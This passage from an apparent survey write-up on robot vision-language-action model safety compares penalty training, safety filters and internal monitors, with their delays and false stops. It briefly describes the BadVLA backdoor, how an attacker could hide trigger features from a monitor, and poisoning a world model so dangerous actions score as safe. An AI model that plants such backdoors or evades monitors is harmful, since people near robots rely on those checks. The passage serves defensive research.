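Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost at that step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The training method raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour when the average cost is above the limit.

The robot practised in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects close together and a knife on the edge of a table. Compared with the best earlier method, which trained for task success alone, safety violations fell by 83.58% and task success rose by 3.85%. In the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, the robot still committed an average of 8.1 violations per run, down from 43.4.

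Limiting the average number of rules a robot breaks per run does not limit any single action. A robot that breaks no rules in 99 runs and 100 rules in the next has the same average as one that breaks one rule in every run. The average also depends on the scenes used for training, and an attacker will look for a patch or an instruction that those scenes did not include. SafeVLA did well on unfamiliar variations of its scenes, but this is weaker evidence that it can resist a computed attack than that it can avoid ordinary accidents.

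*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that training with penalties often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method instead learns to estimate a safe region, meaning the situations in which the robot can still stay safe. It trains the robot to complete tasks within that region and to recover near its edge. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the safety violation score by a further 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. But the estimate of the safe region comes from a learned model that uses camera images. *SafeDojo* (2026) bases its safety violation scores on the predictions of a video world model, so an attacker who corrupted those predictions during training could teach the robot that dangerous actions have low violation scores.

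Safety training adds no computation while the robot works, and it can teach a model caution that is hard to express as a formula. A filter such as AEGIS can be added to a model that is already trained, and it keeps each movement within a limit. The two work well together because a safer model needs fewer corrections from the filter.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

When a VLA acts without producing a plan, a developer can look for warning signs inside the network. Liu and colleagues list several monitors that do this. SAFE uses the model's internal features to detect that a task is failing, and Ask Before You Act calls a person when the model is uncertain about its next output. Bera, a defence against backdoors, looks for parts of the image that attract abnormal attention from the model and reconstructs them.

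These monitors may detect a problem before the robot moves, but they need access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell closed models may not provide. Liu and colleagues add that a signal learned on one model may not work on another, and that an unusual pattern does not necessarily mean the robot is about to do something dangerous. The BadVLA attack separates the features of triggered images from those of normal ones, which such a monitor might notice, but an attacker who controls the training and knows about the monitor could try to make that separation less obvious.

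### Delay and false stops

A check must finish before the movement it is meant to prevent. AEGIS takes about 0.36 milliseconds to correct a movement, under 2% of the time the robot takes for each step. RoboGuard calls a language model once per check and uses about 4,300 tokens. This is acceptable for checking a plan but too slow for checking every motor command.

The filter must also use a recent measurement of the distance. In the one-dimensional example, a robot 1 metre beyond the margin is allowed to move at 1 metre per second. If it carries out a 5-second chunk of movements at that speed without another check, it travels 5 metres. A filter for a VLA that outputs chunks therefore has to measure the distance again before each movement in the chunk.

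Liu and colleagues suggest checks at two speeds. Simple geometric checks would run in every cycle, while a foundation model would examine the situation less often, or when something seemed unusual. The slower check should not share too many weaknesses with the planner. RoboGuard falls short here because, in its tests, GPT-4o both planned and wrote the constraints, using the same map for each.

Even a low false-alarm rate causes frequent stops when a check runs often. A monitor that makes 20 checks a second makes 72,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would stop the robot about seven times an hour. An attacker can also cause false stops. If the forged distance is 1 metre too short, the robot in the example stops 1.5 metres from the obstacle and never reaches its goal. For some robots, stopping is itself dangerous. Liu and colleagues therefore want studies to report false stops,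 delay and recovery along with the number of attacks prevented.

### Where the research effort lies

The August 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues also covers 61 defence studies. The table sets them beside the 58 attack studies, and one study can appear in several rows:

| Part of the robot | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Action interface | 29 | 46 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
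| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Middleware, network and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and other stored context | 2 | 2 |

Three quarters of the defences cover the action interface, where a model's output becomes a command. A last barrier there makes sense if nobody can fully trust the model. But Liu and colleagues point out that a check there may detect a dangerous movement and still miss a forged world state, a poisoned memory or a false claim from another robot. Most of the eight defences for the world state protect it only indirectly, for instance by using it to avoid collisions.

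Like the attack counts, these numbers do not measure risk. Liu and colleagues note that attacks on images and actions are popular partly because they are easy to measure on standard benchmarks. The flaws in Unitree's robots and DJI's vacuum cleaners were in connections and outside services. Only two defence studies cover that area, although ordinary computer security already offers remedies for many such flaws.
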